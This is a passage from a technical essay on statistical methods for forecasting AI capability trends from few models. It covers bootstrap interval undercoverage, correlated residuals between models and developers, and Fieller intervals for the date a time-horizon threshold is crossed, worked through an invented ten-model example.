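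Econometricians generally use the wild bootstrap to test a particular value of the slope. *From Replications to Revelations* (2024), which credits the basic idea to Wu in 1986, sets out the steps for testing whether a coefficient is zero. It notes that earlier studies got better results when they calculated residuals from a fit that assumes the value being tested. To turn the test into an interval, a forecaster tries many growth rates and keeps those the test doesn't reject.

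It is uncertain how far wild bootstrap tests can be trusted with ten data points. In *How Reliable are Bootstrap-based Heteroskedasticity Robust Tests?*, Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2020) examined 960 combinations of test statistic and wild bootstrap for ten observations. They found that for 826 of them, some set of x values and some pattern of unequal scatter make a test at the 5% level reject a true hypothesis nearly every time. Under those conditions, an interval built from the same test would almost always miss the true slope. After further checks, only 16 of the 960 combinations showed no severe failure.

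These are worst cases, and Pötscher and Preinerstorfer acknowledge that a test may work well for a particular set of x values. Ten evenly spaced release dates are not an extreme design. Still, their result means that a test described as "robust to unequal scatter" is not guaranteed to be robust at this sample size. Only two of the procedures stayed valid at the 5% level for 10, 20 and 30 observations, and neither used random signs. Forecasters can check their own release dates with software that Preinerstorfer has published.

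### Why percentile intervals come out too narrow

Each of these methods produces thousands of slopes. The simplest interval, called a percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those slopes. METR calculates its interval for the doubling time in the same way. For residual resampling, the coverage of a percentile interval is easy to work out.

The difference between a resampled slope and the original one is

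b* − b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ* / Sxx

where each eᵢ* is a random draw from the n residuals. The variance of such a draw is Σeᵢ²/n. The textbook formula divides the same sum by n − 2. The standard deviation of the resampled slopes is therefore

√((n − 2)/n) × standard error of b

which for ten models is 0.89 times the textbook standard error. The resampled slopes are also roughly normal, so their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are about 1.96 standard deviations from the center. The correct multiplier for ten models is 2.31, from the t distribution. Combining the two errors, the percentile interval is approximately

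b ± 1.96 × √((n − 2)/n) × standard error of b

If the true errors are independent and normal with equal scatter, (b − true slope) divided by the standard error of b has a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The coverage is then the probability that a t variable lies within 1.96 × √((n − 2)/n) of zero. For ten models, this limit is 1.75 and the coverage is 88%.

| Models | Coverage of nominal 95% percentile interval | Coverage with rescaled residuals | How much narrower the unscaled interval is than the t interval |
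|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82% | 88% | 42% |
| 7 | 84% | 89% | 36% |
| 10 | 88% | 91% | 24% |
| 12 | 90% | 92% | 20% |
| 20 | 92% | 93% | 11% |

With six models, the percentile interval misses the true growth rate 18% of the time instead of 5%. METR's early suggestion that growth had sped up in 2024 rested on only six data points, according to the 2026 forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. METR's later measurements supported the faster pace, but a percentile interval from those six points would have been far too narrow.

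The table's figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the percentiles also reflect chance skewness in a handful of residuals. Hesterberg gives comparable numbers for the mean of a sample, where the fit uses only one degree of freedom. With ten observations, the narrowness of a 95% interval makes it miss the true mean 4.8% of the time on each side, so it covers the mean about 90% of the time. He points out that people often use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which is backward for percentile intervals.

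Drawing ten thousand resamples instead of a thousand makes the bootstrap percentiles more precise, but it does not correct the error that comes from having so few models.

Point resampling has no equally simple formula, because the varying dates widen the spread of slopes while the small residuals narrow it. Goldstein-Greenwood, citing two textbooks, writes that residual resampling generally gives somewhat narrower intervals than point resampling. A point-resampling interval may therefore do better than the figures in the table, but partly because these two faults offset each other.

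### Repairs

The most obvious fix is to multiply every residual by √(n/(n − 2)) before resampling, or divide it by √(1 − hᵢ). The resampled slopes then have the right spread on average. But the percentile interval still extends only about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so coverage for ten models rises only to 91%. Drawing new errors from a normal distribution with standard deviation s gives the same coverage.

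Hesterberg's *expanded percentile interval* instead takes percentiles further out, chosen so that the interval matches a t interval when the data are normal. For a fitted line with unscaled residuals, the lower percentile is

Φ(−t* × √(n/(n − 2)))

where Φ gives the probability below a point in a standard normal distribution. For ten models this is almost exactly 0.5%. A forecaster who wants a 95% interval for the slope should therefore report what the software labels a 99% percentile interval. For six models the lower percentile is 0.03%, which leaves only about three of 10,000 draws below it, so the end of the interval becomes noisy.

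The bootstrap-t goes further and estimates the multiplier from the data. For each resample, the forecaster calculates not only the slope b* but also its standard error, and records

t* = (b* − b) / (standard error of b*)

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these values replace the cut-offs from the t table. The interval runs from b minus the upper percentile times the original standard error to b minus the lower percentile times that standard error. With residual resampling, rescaling the residuals does not change the percentiles, because residuals that are 11% too small shrink the numerator and denominator of each value by the same proportion. With point resampling from six models, one draw in 50 has a standard error of zero, so its value cannot be computed.

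BCa, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", is the interval that statistics textbooks most often recommend. It also moves the percentiles, but for different reasons. Instead of the 2.5th percentile it uses

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)))

and it uses the same formula with +1.96 for the upper end. The number z₀ measures bias, and comes from the share of resampled slopes that fall below the original one. The number a, the acceleration, corrects for skewness, and software usually estimates it by leaving out one observation at a time. If both are zero, the formula returns 2.5% and 97.5%, so BCa becomes an ordinary percentile interval. This is roughly what happens with a slope and symmetric residuals. Hesterberg notes that BCa has no adjustment for narrowness or for uncertainty in the standard error, which are the main problems with ten models.

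In the invented example, where the residuals are well behaved, the methods give approximately these results:

| Nominal 95% interval, ten-model example (invented) | Growth rate, doublings a month | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile or BCa, unscaled residuals | 0.211 to 0.289 | 3.5 to 4.7 |
| Percentile, rescaled residuals | 0.207 to 0.293 | 3.4 to 4.8 |
| Expanded percentile, bootstrap-t or plain t | 0.199 to 0.301 | 3.3 to 5.0 |

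### Simulations with small samples

Most published simulations concern means and correlations rather than trend slopes. Hesterberg simulated means from a normal population and from an exponential one, which has a long right tail. For the normal population, the t interval and the bootstrap-t both did very well even in very small samples, while the percentile interval did poorly. The expanded percentile interval did much better, but still poorly with five observations.

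With exponential data, all the intervals stopped too short on the right, though the bootstrap-t came closest. It needed about 100 observations before its miss rate on each side was within a tenth of the intended 2.5%, while the t interval needed nearly 5,000. Even with these skewed data, the t interval was more accurate than the percentile interval for up to 34 observations. The expanded percentile interval was more accurate than the t interval from seven observations upward.

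*Quantifying Uncertainty* (Zrimšek and Štrumbelj, 2024) reports a larger comparison, with 10,000 simulated samples for each setting and sample sizes that included 4, 8 and 16. It covers means, medians, standard deviations, correlations and extreme percentiles, but not regression slopes. Under the more lenient of its standards, a 95% interval passed if its coverage was between about 92.4% and 97.3%. With eight observations, BCa failed in 89% of the settings, the percentile interval in 78% and the bootstrap-t in 72%. The double bootstrap, which resamples each resample to estimate how far to adjust the percentiles, did best but still failed in half the settings.

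These totals make the bootstrap-t look worse because they include extreme percentiles, where it failed every time. The results for the mean are more relevant to trend fits, since a slope, like the mean, is a weighted sum of the observations. For the mean, the bootstrap-t was the best of the bootstrap methods, failing in 17% of settings across all sample sizes, compared with 25% for the double bootstrap, 46% for BCa and 49% for the percentile interval.

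The t interval was competitive with the double bootstrap on small samples. With eight observations, it was clearly better in four of 36 comparisons for the mean and clearly worse in four. With 16, it was better in eight and worse in 13.

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj also reviewed older simulations, a few of which used sample sizes close to those of AI trend fits. One estimated elasticities, which economists calculate from regression coefficients, using 13 and 15 data points. Conventional formulas did marginally better than BCa and percentile intervals, and the bootstrap methods performed similarly. Another study with the same sample sizes found the double bootstrap better than the percentile interval. BCa did well in a study of correlations in normal data, with coverage of about 94% for ten pairs and 93% for 20, although the conventional interval was closer to 95%. These studies give little reason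 to expect BCa to make the interval from a ten-model trend fit reliable.

### When a plain t interval is better

For the growth rate of a straight-line trend with fewer than twenty models, the plain t interval is usually the best starting point. It is exact when the errors are independent and normal with equal variance. The bootstrap avoids assuming normality by estimating the error distribution from the residuals, but ten residuals are too few for that. Hesterberg suggests that for the smallest samples, adding assumptions may be better than bootstrapping.

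Skewed errors also do less harm to a slope than to a mean. The skewness of the estimated slope is proportional to Σ(xᵢ − x̄)³. This sum is zero when the release dates are symmetric around their average, as in the ten-model example. Large positive errors then pull the slope down in early models as often as they pull it up in late ones, so the skewness cancels. Real release dates are less symmetric. If most of the models are recent, the few early ones are far below the mean date and some skewness remains.

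The bootstrap is more useful when the newest horizons are clearly noisier than the old ones. The forecaster can then compare the t interval with a bootstrap-t interval that uses the wild bootstrap and leverage-corrected residuals. A large difference between them is a warning, even if it is unclear which is right. The bootstrap also works for quantities that have no simple standard error, such as the growth rate after a break whose date the forecaster has estimated from the same data. None of these methods, in its basic form, accounts for groups of models that share a developer or a training method.

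### Leave-one-out checks and published intervals

Forecasters often test a trend by refitting it with one model left out at a time. This is a good way to find out whether a single model is responsible for the result. Leaving out model i changes the slope by

(xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ / (Sxx(1 − hᵢ))

If the last model in the example has a typical residual of +0.8 doublings, leaving it out lowers the growth rate from 0.250 to 0.233 doublings per month and lengthens the doubling time from 4.0 to 4.3 months. Leaving out a middle model with the same residual changes the doubling time by less than 1%.

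The range of results from such a check is generally much narrower than a confidence interval and can't serve as one. Each refit shares nine of its ten models with the full fit, so the results are similar. The jackknife, a resampling method that predates the bootstrap, estimates a standard error by multiplying the standard deviation of the leave-one-out slopes by (n − 1)/√n, which is about 2.8 for ten models.

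*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI models with human experts on their judgment about research experiments. One of its scores, the compute multiplier, has a doubling time of 2.7 months after a break in the trend, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. In a series of checks on the analysis, including one that dropped the two newest models, the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. None of the choices tested changed the estimate much, but the 95% interval is much wider than that range and includes doubling times almost twice as long as the estimate. Dropping the two newest models did weaken the evidence for the break, which appeared in 82% of the bootstrap draws, compared with at least 91% in every other check.

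A June 2026 study of time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning also repeated its fit with one model left out at a time. One variant gave a doubling time of 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612 days. The upper end is about four times the lower end, compared with 1.5 times in the ten-model example.

The shape of that interval partly indicates how it was calculated. A plain t interval is symmetric in the growth rate, so one centered on a doubling time of 319 days with a slow end of 612 would have a fast end of 216 days, not 155. The published ends are each about a factor of two from the center, which could result from taking percentiles of resampled doubling times or from calculating the interval on the logarithm of the doubling time. The three numbers aren't enough to tell which method was used.

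How to read the interval depends on which calculation produced it and what was resampled. If the draws changed only the tasks, the interval, though already wide, leaves out part of the scatter between models. If the draws changed the models and the interval's ends are plain percentiles, its real coverage is probably below the stated level. This ambiguity is common outside AI forecasting too. Puth, Neuhäuser and Ruxton, in *On the variety of methods for calculating confidence intervals by bootstrapping*, found that authors often don't specify which bootstrap interval they used, although the methods can give markedly different results on the same sample.

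## How many independent data points the models provide

The t interval and the bootstraps in the last section all assume that the models' residuals are independent. This assumption fits AI models badly, because they share developers, training methods and test tasks, and because frontier lists leave out models that failed to beat their predecessors. If ten models provide only as much information as five independent ones, the interval for the growth rate should be wider, and a prior will have more influence on the result.

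The effective sample size is the number of independent data points that would give the same precision as the dependent ones at hand. It depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same ten models can have different effective sample sizes for their average level and their growth rate.

### Where the dependence comes from

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a developer often builds several releases on the same base model. These releases can all lie above the trend, and this shared deviation makes the usual standard error too small. An unusually good base model can come early or late, so the deviation doesn't bias the slope in a predictable direction. In any single history, though, it can change the slope considerably. If the last three models in the invented ten-model example shared an extra 0.8 doublings, the growth rate would rise from 0.250 to 0.275.

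Because developers copy each other, a lucky advance at one company also raises other companies' models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. The ten strongest models, which came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among others, were within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so that gap is about four months of progress. When a new training method spreads this fast, it lifts most later models from any developer, and the residuals come in streaks. Again, the slope has no systematic bias if such methods arrive at random times, but its interval is too narrow. A recent advance steepens the fitted line, and a short series can't show whether growth has sped up for good or only stepped up once.

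Shared test tasks do less damage, since an error common to every model cancels out of the slope.

### Lists that keep only record-setters

A strict frontier list admits a model only if it beats every earlier one. The next entry therefore depends on the last. If the previous record had residual e_last, a new model can join the list only if

e_new > e_last − b × (months since the last record)

Suppose the last record in the ten-model example was 0.8 doublings above the trend, which rises by one doubling every four months. A model released four months later needs a residual above −0.2 to set a record. About 60% of models would have one, and their average residual would be +0.52. If the last record was 0.8 doublings below the trend, nearly every new model would set a record, and the average would be only +0.03. The residuals on the list of records are therefore positively correlated, even if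 the models' true residuals are independent.

The filter also removes low residuals, so the models that qualify after the high record have a standard deviation of 0.52 doublings instead of 0.8. Both effects make a standard error calculated from the list too small.

Selection can also bias the slope, usually upward. The first model on the list did not have to beat an earlier one, so on average it is lower relative to the trend than later entries. Growth in the number of releases has a larger effect. With a scatter of 0.8 doublings, the best of three models is on average 0.68 doublings above the trend, and the best of ten is 1.23 above it. If the number of competing models grew from three to ten during the 36 months of the example, the frontier would grow at about 0.265 doublings per month instead of 0.250. The extra growth is real if the scatter reflects differences between models, because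 the best available model has then improved faster than the average one, but not if the scatter is measurement error.

Published trend fits differ in how strictly they filter models. Ho and colleagues fitted their frontier trend only to models that were the best available at release, and got a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Kwa and colleagues used 12 frontier models and left four near-frontier models out of the main fit.

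### Measured correlations between models

The most direct evidence comes from answers to individual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some pairs made nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

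Kim and colleagues also studied what makes models agree. On the 71-model leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the 349-model leaderboard, sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8. Strong models make similar mistakes even when different companies built them. Since models of similar strength are usually released around the same time, a forecaster who groups models only by developer may miss much of the dependence between them.

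*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of the answers may have leaked into the training data, which could affect these correlations.

These correlations describe which questions the models get wrong, but the standard error of the slope depends on the correlation between the models' residuals from the trend, which neither study measured. Ho and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They predict each model's score on a benchmark from its overall capability, and the prediction errors group by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Claude models would therefore probably share positive residuals on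 a test suite made mostly of software tasks. The strength of that correlation is unknown, so the following calculations assume a value of 0.5.

### Serial correlation in the ten-model example

The simplest description of streaks is that neighboring residuals have correlation ρ, residuals two places apart have correlation ρ², those three apart ρ³, and so on. For the mean of a long series, this multiplies the variance by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so that

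effective sample size = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 the variance is three times as large and ten models count as 3.3. But this textbook factor of three applies to the mean of a long series, and a trend fit estimates a slope from a short one. The factor for the slope is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)ρ^|i−j| / Sxx

which for ten evenly spaced models and ρ = 0.5 comes to 1.9. It is below three because a long streak partly acts as a shift of the whole series, and such a shift does not change the slope. In a very long series the slope's factor would also approach three. Dividing ten by 1.9 gives an effective sample size of 5.3 for the growth rate.

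The residuals also tend to be smaller than the true errors. Least squares tilts and shifts the line towards streaks of points on the same side of the trend, so the line absorbs some of the correlated error. With ρ = 0.5, the usual estimate of the residual variance is on average 31% too low, so a measured scatter of 0.8 doublings suggests a true scatter of about 0.96.

Together, the two problems make the correct standard error √(1.9 ÷ 0.69) = 1.66 times as large as the usual formula gives, or 0.037 instead of 0.022. The nominal 95% interval extends 2.31 reported standard errors on each side of the estimate, which is only 2.31 ÷ 1.66 = 1.39 correct standard errors, so it contains the true growth rate about 80% of the time.

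Measuring more models within the same period adds little information about the slope if the correlation between models depends on the time between their releases. With a correlation of 0.5 at four months, the standard error of the slope fitted to all ten models is only about 4% smaller than that of a line through only the first and last models. Hundreds more models within the same 36 months would barely change the standard error, but a longer span would reduce it.

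### Models grouped by developer

The other standard description puts the models in groups, or clusters. Two models from the same developer have correlation ρ, and two from different developers have none. If every developer has m models, the effective sample size for the mean is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Five developers with two models each and ρ = 0.5 give 6.7. For the slope, the release dates matter too. Let D_g be the sum of (xᵢ − x̄) over the models of developer g. The variance of the slope is then multiplied by

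1 + ρ(ΣD_g² / Sxx − 1)

If each developer releases its models close together, D_g is large for developers near either end of the series, and the variance rises. If each developer's models are spread over the whole period, the positive and negative distances cancel, and the variance can fall. A developer whose models are always above the trend then raises both ends of the line.

The table applies both descriptions to the ten-model example, keeping the measured scatter at 0.8 doublings. The coverage figures are approximate.

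| Dependence in the ten-model example (invented) | Variance of slope relative to independence | Correct standard error | 95% interval for doubling time, months | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.022 | 3.3 to 5.0 | 95% |
| Neighbors correlated at 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.028 | 3.2 to 5.4 | 89% |
| Neighbors correlated at 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.037 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 80% |
| Neighbors correlated at 0.75 | 2.1 | 0.051 | 2.7 to 7.5 | 65% |
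| Five developers releasing in rotation, ρ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.019 | 3.4 to 4.9 | 97% |
| Five developers, each with two models in a row, ρ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.028 | 3.2 to 5.4 | 89% |
| Three developers with three, four and three models in a row, ρ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.035 | 3.0 to 5.9 | 82% |

The fifth row shows that grouping by developer does not always require a wider interval. The recalculated intervals in the other rows are probably still somewhat too narrow, because they use the t multiplier for ten independent models.

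### Why ten residuals cannot reveal the correlation

Ten models are too few to estimate ρ from the residuals well enough to correct the interval. Fitting a line forces the residuals to sum to zero and removes any trend in them, so they change sign more often than the true errors do. The measured correlation between neighboring residuals averages −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.26, when the true errors are independent, and only about 0.09 when their true correlation is 0.5. These averages differ by little more than one standard deviation, so a test at the 5% level would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more often than it would detect it.

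A forecaster who adjusted for a measured correlation of 0.09 would raise the standard error from 0.022 to only 0.024, when it should be 0.037. A measured correlation near zero is weak evidence of independence. A high one is also ambiguous, because fitting a straight line to a curved trend also produces streaks of points above or below the line.

### Remedies for serial correlation

Generalized least squares uses the correlations between the errors to fit the line. If the forecaster knew that ρ was 0.5, this method would reduce the standard error of the slope by only about 4% compared with ordinary least squares. Its main benefit is a correct standard error, but that requires knowing ρ, which ten residuals are too few to determine. Kwa and colleagues report that weighted least squares gave about the same trend as ordinary least squares, but that check concerns how much weight each model gets,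 not the correlation between models.

A block bootstrap draws runs of neighboring residuals instead of single ones, which preserves the correlation within each run. Ten models allow five separate blocks of two or two blocks of five. Blocks of two lose the correlation between one block and the next, so even with perfectly measured residuals they would multiply the variance by about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Blocks of five preserve nearly all the relevant correlation, but two blocks give almost no information about how much blocks vary.

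### Remedies for a handful of developers

Economists face a similar problem when they study workers in a few states or pupils in a few schools. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2008), Cameron, Gelbach and Miller simulated groups of 30 observations with correlated errors and tested a true hypothesis at the 5% level. With five groups, a test that ignored the grouping rejected the hypothesis 43% of the time. A correction based on the right correlation structure still rejected it 13% of the time, so the matching 95% interval would have contained the true value 87% of the time.

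Part of the remaining error came from using the normal multiplier of 1.96. Cameron and colleagues suggest using a t distribution with degrees of freedom no greater than the number of groups, and they tried the number of groups minus two. Five developers would then give 3 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3.18, while three developers would give 1 degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7. In the ten-model example, with the multiplier of 12.7 and even the uncorrected standard error of 0.022, the interval for the growth rate would run from −0.03 to 0.53 doublings a month, which includes zero growth.

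The common alternative is a cluster-robust standard error, which estimates the correlation within each group from the residuals instead of assuming a form for it. It is reliable only with many groups and is usually too small when there are few. Cameron and colleagues cite simulations with ten groups in which the bias was between 9% and 16%.

Resampling whole developers also has problems. With three developers there are only ten different combinations, and one draw in nine consists of the same developer three times. With five there are 126 combinations, but fewer than 4% of draws include all five developers. The problem is worse when developers' models cover different periods. METR's series begins with OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, so a draw without OpenAI omits the earliest models, and the slope then depends on a much shorter period.

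The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every model and its date, and flips the signs of all of a developer's residuals together. In Cameron and colleagues' simulations, it rejected true hypotheses at close to the intended 5% rate, even with five groups. Canay, Santos and Shaikh later showed in *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters* that this result should hold more generally if each group has many observations and the explanatory variables are distributed similarly across groups. AI trend fits usually meet neither condition. A developer may have only two or three models on the list, and some developers started years after others.

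Having few developers also limits how small a p-value can be. Five developers allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Flipping every sign gives an effect of the same size in the opposite direction, so a two-sided test has only 16 distinct results and its smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%. A strictly applied 5% test can therefore never reject any growth rate, and the corresponding 95% interval is infinitely wide. With three developers, the smallest p-value is 25%. Webb's six-valued multipliers provide more patterns, but Canay and colleagues found that their own guarantee does not extend to those multipliers. *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors* reports that cluster-robust standard errors and the earlier bootstrap methods perform poorly with fewer than eleven groups.

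Another approach, which Cameron and colleagues attribute to Ibragimov and Müller, fits a separate trend to each group and treats the resulting slopes as the data. It works when developers have different release dates, but each developer needs a series long enough to estimate its own slope. With three such developers, there are 2 degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 4.3.

None of these methods can recover a correlation when the data contain little information about it. A forecaster with ten models does better to state an assumed correlation and give the interval for several values, as in the table. A correlation of 0.5 between neighboring models seems a reasonable central case when most of the models come from a few developers. That choice is a judgment, so the reader should also see the intervals for 0.25 and 0.75.

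### Thousands of ratings for twenty models

Collecting more data about each model does not increase the number of models. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked people with relevant job experience to rate AI answers to text-based work tasks. Each participant rated answers from five models, and an answer counted as a success if the participant thought a manager would accept it without edits. The study then related success to task length and model release date.

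The first version used 8,953 ratings of frontier models. The log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose by 0.369 a year (standard error 0.038), which implied that task length doubled every 3.8 months. A July 2026 revision used 31,596 such ratings and gave a rise of 0.411 a year (standard error 0.020) and a doubling time of 2.7 months. Most of the fall in doubling time came from a flatter estimated relationship between success and task length, which means that a given rise in success corresponds to a larger increase in length.

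The number of ratings grew by a factor of 3.5 and the standard error shrank by a factor of about 1.9, the square root of 3.5, as expected if the ratings were the only source of uncertainty. But the list of frontier models hardly changed. The revision has 20 models from six developers, and counts GPT-5 with and without extended thinking as two models.

Mertens and colleagues clustered their standard errors by participant. This is a sensible precaution, because a lenient participant is lenient toward all five answers. It does not allow for the fact that all the ratings of one model share that model's own deviation from the trend. The variance of the estimated trend has roughly two parts:

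(scatter of models around the trend)² / Sxx + noise from the ratings

where Sxx is calculated from the models' release dates. More ratings shrink the second part and leave the first unchanged.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the first part could be. Suppose the 20 models scatter around the trend by 0.2 in log-odds, or about five percentage points when the success rate is near 60%, and their release dates have a standard deviation of 0.6 years. Even with unlimited ratings and independent models, the standard error would be 0.2 ÷ (0.6 × √20) = 0.075, nearly four times the published 0.020. If the relationship to task length is held fixed, the published standard error gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 3.0 months for the doubling time. Including the assumed scatter between models widens the interval to 1.9 to 4.5 months, and correlation among models from the same six developers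 could widen it further.

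## From an uncertain slope to an interval for the crossing date

Dividing the doublings that remain after the last release by each end of the growth-rate interval gives an interval for the crossing date, but it is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted horizon at the last release. In the invented ten-model example, that horizon is 8 hours and 4.38 doublings remain. Dividing 4.38 by 0.301 and by 0.199 doublings per month gives 14.6 to 22.0 months after the last release, with a central estimate of 17.5.

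### The crossing date as a ratio

Finding the x at which a fitted line reaches a chosen y is called inverse regression. It is easiest to count from the average release date x̄, because a least-squares line always passes through the average point. If ȳ is the average log horizon, y₀ the log of the threshold and b the growth rate, then

crossing date = x̄ + d, where d = (y₀ − ȳ) / b

In the example, the average release date is 18 months before the last release. The fitted horizon on that date is about 21 minutes, which is 8.88 doublings below 167 hours. At 0.25 doublings a month, d is 35.5 months. Subtracting 18 puts the crossing 17.5 months after the last release, as before.

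Both parts of the ratio are estimates. The denominator, the growth rate, is the main problem because equal errors in it shift the date by unequal amounts. If growth is 0.05 doublings a month faster than estimated, the crossing comes 5.9 months earlier, but if it is 0.05 slower, the crossing comes 8.9 months later.

These shifts are larger than the shortcut's because a line with a different slope pivots around the average point, not its right-hand end. When scatter makes the line too steep, it also makes the line too high at the last release, and both errors make the predicted crossing earlier. In the example, the two errors have a correlation of 0.84. Redoing the shortcut from the average point with the same two growth rates gives 11.5 to 26.6 months, which is close to the correct answer.

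Some forecasters might prefer to regress release dates on log horizons, which gives a date directly. In the example, this puts the crossing at 15.5 months instead of 17.5. Least squares then treats the scatter as error in the dates and pulls the prediction toward the average release date, which always makes the forecast earlier when the threshold is far above the data.

### The delta method

The delta method, also called the Taylor method, replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near the estimate. A small error in ȳ changes the crossing date by 1/b times that error, and a small error in b changes it by d/b times that error. The errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated if the models' residuals are independent with equal scatter, so their squares add:

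standard error of crossing date = (s / b) × √(1/n + d² / Sxx)

In the example, the standard error is 3.2 × √(0.100 + 0.957), or 3.3 months. Multiplying it by 2.31, the t value for 8 degrees of freedom, gives a margin of 7.6 months on each side and an interval of 9.9 to 25.1 months. Uncertainty in the growth rate accounts for 91% of the variance, and this share rises with the distance to the threshold.

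The delta interval has nearly the right width but is centered too early. It extends equally far on either side of 17.5 months, but slow growth delays the crossing more than fast growth advances it. By the exact method described next, the interval leaves about 4.5% beyond its late end and 1.1% before its early end, instead of 2.5% at each.

### Fieller's interval

The statistician Fieller developed the exact method in papers between 1932 and 1954. It tests every possible crossing date against the data and keeps those that the test does not reject.

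Take a candidate date d months after the average release date. If the true trend crosses the threshold on that date, then y₀ − ȳ − bd should differ from zero only by chance. Its standard error is s√(1/n + d²/Sxx), and dividing by this gives a quantity with a t distribution on n − 2 degrees of freedom. The interval contains every d for which

|y₀ − ȳ − bd| ≤ t* × s√(1/n + d²/Sxx)

On the usual plot, the trend line has a curved 95% confidence band around it. Fieller's interval covers the dates at which a horizontal line at 167 hours is inside that band.

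Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation. Its solutions are

[d ± (t*s/b) × √((1 − g)/n + d²/Sxx)] / (1 − g), where g = (t* × standard error of b / b)²

and the d on the right is the estimate, 35.5 months. The quantity g compares the half-width of the growth-rate interval with the growth rate itself. In the example it is (0.051 ÷ 0.25)², or 0.041. The solutions are 29.2 and 45.0 months after the average release date, which is 11.2 to 27.0 months after the last release. The interval extends 6.4 months below the central estimate and 9.4 above it.

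Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, prove that Fieller's intervals have exactly the stated coverage for the ratio of two means when the data are normal. The same holds for a trend line with independent, normal errors and equal scatter. The same calculation gives about 8 to 36 months with a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring models, the central case suggested earlier.

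### When the interval has no upper end

As g approaches 1, the divisor 1 − g approaches zero and the late end of the interval goes to infinity. The condition g < 1 means the growth rate is more than t* standard errors from zero. Fieller's 95% interval for the crossing date therefore has a finite late end only if the 95% interval for the growth rate excludes zero.

The full ten-model example is far from that limit, with a growth rate 11 standard errors above zero. But forecasters often refit a trend to the newest models in case growth has sped up. The next table shows such refits, assuming for simplicity that each subset has the same fitted line and scatter of 0.8 doublings.

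| Newest models used (invented example) | 95% interval for growth rate | Delta method, months after last release | Fieller, months after last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.199 to 0.301 | 9.9 to 25.1 | 11.2 to 27.0 |
| 7 | 0.153 to 0.347 | 5.6 to 29.4 | 8.9 to 36.7 |
| 5 | 0.049 to 0.451 | −3.5 to 38.6 | 5.6 to 124 |
| 4 | −0.135 to 0.635 | −19.3 to 54.4 | 2.6 to no upper end |

With five models, the late end of the interval is more than ten years away, and with four the interval has no late end. The delta method still gives finite dates in both cases, but some of them fall before the last release, when the fitted trend was still well short of the threshold.

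With four models, Fieller's method also keeps a second set of dates, more than 49 months before the last release. These come from falling trends, which would have been above 167 hours in the distant past and later dropped below it. A forecaster can discard those dates as absurd, but the interval has no upper end because falling and flat trends are still compatible with the data.

Von Luxburg and Franz explain the same behavior with a picture. For a trend fit, the horizontal axis shows the growth rate and the vertical axis shows the doublings still needed. Each possible date is the slope of a line from the origin, since months equal doublings divided by growth rate. The data give an ellipse of plausible pairs, and the interval contains the slopes of all lines from the origin that touch it. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where growth is zero, the lines become arbitrarily steep. If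 the ellipse contains the origin, no date can be excluded. This requires a threshold close to the average of the data, so it seldom affects forecasts.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists, argues that no method can avoid infinite intervals. A result he calls the Gleser–Hwang theorem shows that any procedure that always gives finite limits for a ratio can have coverage arbitrarily far below the stated level, unless the true denominator cannot be close to zero. A forecaster who is sure that the denominator cannot be close to zero has information from outside the trend fit, and should state it as a prior.

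The theorem also applies to forecasters who report a date range only when it is finite. Franz points out that the coverage of the ranges they report can be arbitrarily low. The infinite ranges count as successes in the 95%, so leaving them out removes only successes.

In his guide, he applies Fieller's method and several others to a ratio from a published experiment. The ratio's denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while all the others gave upper limits below 10.

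Franz considers the delta method safe when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. His published simulations used samples of 20 and 500, for which t* is close to 2, and the rule is too lenient for very small samples. With the five newest models in the table, the standard error is about a quarter of the growth rate, which satisfies the rule, but the delta method's interval ends at 39 months and Fieller's at 124. Checking g is safer because it includes t*.

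### Percentiles of bootstrapped dates

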